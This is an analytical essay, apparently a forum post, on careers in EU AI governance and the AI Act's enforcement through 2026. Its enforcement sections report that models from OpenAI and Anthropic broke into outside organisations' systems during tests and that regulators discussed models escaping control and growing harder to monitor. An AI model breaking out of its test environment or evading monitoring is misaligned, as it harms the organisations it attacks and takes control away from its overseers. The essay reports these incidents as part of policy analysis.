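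The leadership posts took longest to fill. The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser only among its own staff. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ anyone suitable. The Commission found nobody and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*.

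The AI Safety unit had no head for its first 18 months. In December 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the post had gone to an official with two decades in digital policy. The office also now has a scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who researches ways to prove that automated systems behave as intended. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* gives no date for his appointment beyond the start of enforcement. The citizenship rule and the gap between public and private pay remain.

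### Ways in

The most direct route is a contract post at the Office. In August 2026 a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, *Staff member at the Safety Unit of the EU AI Office*, advertised technical, legal, operational and paralegal enforcement work, with a deadline of 8 September. The Office also takes expressions of interest through an online form. Contract posts open irregularly, and the Commission never publicly advertises many of its temporary posts.

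That is the main case for the Blue Book traineeship, a five-month internship at the Commission. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a February 2026 forum post by current and former Commission staff, calls it the most common way in for young people. One of them guessed in the comments that 10 to 20% of trainees stay on, usually those with a technical, legal or economic background. Trainees who get a temporary contract earn about €3,000 to €4,000 a month after tax. One or two years of prior work experience seem to help.

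The third route is the AD5 exam, the entry-level competition for permanent officials. Any EU citizen with a bachelor's degree can apply, and starting pay is around €6,000 a month after tax. Those who pass join a reserve list from which the institutions may recruit, so passing does not guarantee a job. The 2026 list has 1,490 places, ten times as many as in 2019, the year of the last general competition.

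The forum post assumed about 25,000 applicants, as in 2019, and guessed that the institutions would hire about one in three people on the list. It warned that the true number of applicants would probably be higher. On its assumptions:

1,490 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 6.0% reach the list

6.0% × 1/3 ≈ 2.0% get a job, or one in 50

Euronews (2026) expected 50,000 to 60,000 applicants. The final count in EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026), from the office that runs the exam, was 174,727, of whom 45% were Italian. With that number:

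1,490 ÷ 174,727 ≈ 0.85% reach the list

0.85% × 1/3 ≈ 0.28% get a job, or about one in 350

The odds are therefore about seven times worse than the forum estimate. They may even be worse than in 2019, when 22,644 candidates competed for 147 places but the institutions seem to have hired most of those who passed. Someone who prepares properly has better odds than the average, since many applicants may never sit the tests. If half of the applicants skipped the tests, one in 59 of the rest would reach the list.

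Passing the exam would still not guarantee a job on AI. The process is also slow. EU Training's *EPSO news* (2026) gives October or November 2026 as the expected date for the reasoning tests, with the remaining tests later. The AI Office is therefore unlikely to hire anyone through the exam before 2027, which matters if AGI is close.

### Is the field still neglected?

The 2026 forum post estimates that roughly two dozen EAs, or people close to EA, work in the EU institutions. This figure and the 2022 figure of five can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the older one counted people working full-time on AI governance, while the newer one covers all causes but only people inside the institutions. The post says that most of its main areas, which also include animal welfare, global health and biosecurity, have only one or two such people each. A dozen or more could therefore be working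 on AI, though both numbers are guesses.

The number of capable people working on AGI governance matters more than whether they call themselves EAs, so counting EAs may be the wrong test. The AI Safety unit alone now has around 40 people, still short of the 100 that the chairs asked for.

The forum post also argues that an EA in government has an unusually large effect because the next candidate would care about different things. This is plausible for a unit that handles farm subsidies, but less convincing for the AI Safety unit, which recruits specialists in AI risk and whose vacancies appear on EA job boards. The next candidate there may well share the same concerns, so a new hire adds most when the post would otherwise have stayed empty.

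### Fit and career capital

The citizenship rule supports the 2022 post's point about personal fit, because it gives EU citizens an advantage at the AI Office that they have nowhere else. But a European with technical skills can also work for AISI, which often pays more and employs many more people in the field. The case for Brussels is stronger for lawyers and policy specialists, whose knowledge of EU law is less useful in London.

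The later post is more cautious about flexibility than the earlier one. Officials can change subject relatively easily in theory, but in practice the first unit they join strongly affects where they go next. Most Commission jobs have little influence. A few give fairly junior people control over a chapter of a law or tens of millions of euros, but outsiders struggle to tell which ones. The post therefore recommends talking to insiders before choosing a unit. The pay and job security are as good as hanadulset said, at least for permanent officials.

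### Training schemes

Training for Good, a charity founded in 2021, ran the EU Tech Policy Fellowship to bring more people into the field. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* gives the charity's forecast that four to eight people would move into full-time work on AI governance in Europe in 2023. Training for Good later split into Tarbell, which supports journalism and publishes Transformer, and the Talos Network, which took over the fellowship.

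Talos now runs a reading group, a summit in Brussels and paid placements of four to six months, as CFG, one of the hosts, said when it welcomed new fellows in October 2025. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Talos put its annual budget at about $2.9 million, listed 17 think tank placements and said it planned to train 35 to 40 more fellows in two cohorts. The field is clearly more mature than it was.

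These figures cover money, places and hopes. They do not show how many fellows found lasting jobs, or how many would have found them without help. The second number is hard to estimate because the fellowships are so selective. Mason-Williams (2025), in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, recalls being one of 20 people chosen from thousands of applicants, and people chosen that way tend to do well anyway. Nobody can credit the fellowships with the growth of the AI Office, which followed from the law, or with the Code, whose lead authors were already established.

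The same caution applies to hanadulset's post: nothing connects the people it influenced to the jobs that came later.

### Political capital

The post predicted that work on the AI Act would lead to advisory roles. The best place to check this is the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission appointed the panel's members for two years on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

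The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. He earlier led the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, worked on the AI Act in Brussels for The Future Society, a think tank, while lawmakers were negotiating it. Moës is close to the kind of person the post described, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh gained standing mainly through research on extreme risks.

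Four of the 13 people who led the work on the Code also sit on the panel: Anderljung, Bengio, Samwald and the copyright specialist Céline Castets-Renard. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, is also a member (CAIS, 2026). As the post expected, work on one policy file led to influence over the next. But members need not be EU citizens, and someone can join from a university in Montreal without having worked in Brussels.

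The older pattern that hanadulset described has held up better inside the Commission. Sioli and Delescluse had each spent about two decades or more in EU or digital policy before they took charge, while the scientific adviser and several technical staff came from outside. People seem to reach management through long service, and advisory or technical jobs through expertise.

The panel has already discussed the subjects that concerned the post's readers. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped control, the growing difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës met the national governments' representatives on the AI Board in November. The panel can warn and advise, but the Commission decides whether to act on a warning.

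## Enforcement and influence outside Europe since August 2026

Until August 2026 the AI Office could talk to companies about their duties but could not compel them to do anything. That changed on 2 August, a year after the duties for general-purpose models began. The European Commission's online edition of the Act lists four powers. From the mildest to the most severe, they are:

1. Demanding information. Under *Article 91*, a provider must hand over its documentation and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance.
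2. Evaluating the model. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model, or have independent experts test it, if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Requiring changes. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Imposing fines. Under *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

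The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover exceeds €15 million. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text sets the same 3% for every offence.

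The power to evaluate is broader than the Act's wording suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), access to the servers that run it, and all the access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off its logs so that it cannot see which tests they run. In 2022 hanadulset hoped for an agency with a mandate to probe and audit AI code, and had in mind that it would have 20 years of practice before an emergency came. The EU now has such an agency, which has been practicing for four months.

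The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The leading companies replace their models so quickly that this later deadline mostly applies to older products.

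### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending law of 8 July, did not change these powers but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

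Other parts of the Act went ahead on 2 August. Chatbots must now tell users they are talking to an AI, and the authorities can enforce the bans on manipulative systems and some kinds of social scoring, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content.

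For people concerned about AGI, the postponement does little direct harm, because the duties for the most capable models are in force. Its indirect drawback is more work for a small office. Under the proposal, as Christoph described it in May, the AI Office would also become the only supervisor of products that a company builds on its own model. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

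### The first four months

The European Commission describes the AI Office's technical dialogues with companies as the "first tool of choice" and keeps its powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found supervision before August very cooperative.

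Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, explained the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published the required summary of their training data.

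In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The German news agency dpa reported the Commission's demand on 9 October (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

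In November, Uuk described further questions from the Commission. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

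The Commission may lack a legal basis to act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission can point to Article 55, which covers risks that come from developing a model. The lawyers could answer that the article binds only companies with a model on the market, and that a model still being tested is not yet on it. Much may therefore depend on whether the companies were already selling the models they were testing.

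The answer matters more for AGI than the size of any fine, because if the lawyers are right, the Act applies to a dangerous model only once a company decides to sell it, and the worst damage could happen before then.

### Did the law arrive in time?

The post's five-year limit for EU law to take effect ran until early 2027. The duties for general-purpose models began about three and a half years after the post, and enforcement began about four and a half years after it, roughly six months before the limit.

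This only just meets the five-year deadline. The five years were meant to give the law time to reshape industry and research, and four months of questions can hardly have done that. The high-risk rules miss the deadline.

The strongest argument for the law's timing is that companies began to adapt before anyone could punish them. Most of the relevant companies signed the Code, and a company has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will fall into the top tier. By August 2026, the AI Office had spent a year discussing risk assessments with them.

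Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". More than four months have passed without a formal case.

Penalties could take much longer. Christoph regards the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X that December and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened this winter would lead to a fine around the end of 2028.

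### Is the EU too slow?

In the comments on the post, hanadulset accepted that speed matters most if governments must act within three to six months. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, so a formal case in December or January would come five or six months later. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained to Soares in July that Europe had met the incident with "silence". The Commission had no powers to use yet, and it sent its first requests three weeks after receiving those powers.

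Legislation has sometimes moved quickly too. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images from its Grok tool appeared on the platform. A ban on systems that make such images began to apply 11 months later. The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, although its main effect was a delay, which is easier to agree on than a new duty.

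The power to keep a model off the market at short notice answers the objection on paper, but using it against a leading American model would hurt European customers and provoke the US government. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) notes that companies develop the most advanced models largely outside the EU, and that other models are imperfect substitutes. A sales ban in Europe would also not stop a model that was out of control in a Californian laboratory. For that kind of emergency, the commenter who thought a catastrophe would call for fast, decisive action still has the stronger argument.

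### Do companies apply the rules everywhere?

No case has emerged of a company changing its safety practice worldwide and citing the Act as the reason, which would be the best evidence for a de facto Brussels Effect. There are still good reasons to expect some effect. A company trains a model once, guards one set of weights and usually runs one set of dangerous-capability tests, so a separate European version of its safety work would make little sense. This is Bradford's condition of non-divisible production.

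OpenAI's behaviour fits this. In August 2025 it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as complying with the state's requirements. It evidently preferred one standard to several and found the European one acceptable.

But the companies had written safety frameworks before the EU asked for them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. The Code came more than a year later, so the companies also influenced the EU.

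Companies can also exclude Europe instead of applying EU rules everywhere. Meta's 2025 terms for its Llama 4 models deny developers based in the EU the right to use them.

The Code probably did more to hold companies to existing promises than to create new practices. This still has some value because a company can weaken its own standard at any time, as Anthropic did with insider threats, but a signatory that drops a safeguard required by the Code has to answer to the AI Office.

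Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast is hard to score on this point. Their strongest prediction was about high-risk products, and it remains untested because the rules for those products were postponed.

### Do other governments copy them?

Two American states have passed laws aimed at the same companies. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after agreeing on amendments with legislators.

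| | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation at which the main duties begin | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Written safety framework | Yes, under the Code | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
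| Independent testing | Yes, as a rule, under the Code | Not required | Not required |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 clearly resembles the EU rules, but most of the similarity arose independently, since California had other sources for these ideas. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, before EU negotiators settled on 10^25. State senator Scott Wiener used it in an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then drew on a report by a group of Californian experts for SB 53. The duty to publish a framework resembles what companies had promised in Seoul.

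SB 53 also requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, which the EU's Code does not require. New York copied mainly from California, and Hochul presented her state's law as building on California's.

The EU may still have made these laws easier to pass, because companies that had accepted similar duties in Europe would find it harder to tell American legislators that they were unworkable. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it changed any votes.

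South Korea is a better example of European influence. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI and requires labels on AI-generated content. It also requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. All three provisions resemble parts of the EU's law, although the Korean law has no list of banned uses. Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy parts of the EU Act. That looks right for the Act's approach to risky uses, but much less so for its approach to the most advanced models, which matter most for AGI.

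### Washington and the EU's partnerships

The American federal government has resisted EU technology rules. Soares reported that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would probably meet the same response, so the Commission has a reason to settle for binding promises under Article 93 instead.

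The White House then turned to voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

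The accord's outside auditors resemble the independent testers in the EU's Code, but there is no evidence that the White House borrowed the idea. Meta accepted the American commitments after refusing to sign the Code, so outside scrutiny by itself may not have been its main objection. The White House got promises from the main companies within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, while the EU has moved more slowly but can enforce its rules.

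The post expected the EU to spread its approach through international bodies, and the EU is trying to do so. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement at a UN meeting, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) asked for cooperation based on independent science and warned of a "race to the bottom". Virkkunen is also pursuing common rules through the G7 and G20. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The EU had not persuaded Trump, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress would take time.

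Technical cooperation is more promising. Christoph points to a network in which the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others are developing common methods for evaluating advanced models. If the AI Office's evaluations produce useful results, other governments could use them without copying the Act. But so far the partnerships have produced more talks than rules, and some of the newest proposals come from outside the EU. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups asked the EU in an open letter to back Canada's idea for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

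### Do the rules favour China?

The post also warned that strict EU rules could slow American labs more than Chinese ones. Some evidence supports this. The two companies that may soon face formal proceedings are both American, and American developers have more European sales to lose from a recall. A Chinese company that gives its models away online may have few European sales or offices that the Commission could use to put pressure on it.

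But the law applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because of their own security incidents, so that attention is weak evidence that the rules are biased. The known burden on them so far is mainly documents, tests and answers to questions. There is no public evidence that the Act has delayed an American training run.

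If the research exemption is as broad as the lawyers say, the Act can do little to control a dangerous model inside a laboratory or to slow the research that would decide a race with China. A critic can therefore hardly argue both that the Act leaves laboratories alone and that it holds them back.

The EU is increasingly trying to catch up in AI. The experts whom the AI Office consulted in 2026 called computing infrastructure and energy the most urgent priorities and thought the next one or two years could be decisive for Europe. If the Commission follows their advice, it will help speed up the technology that its AI Safety unit has to supervise.
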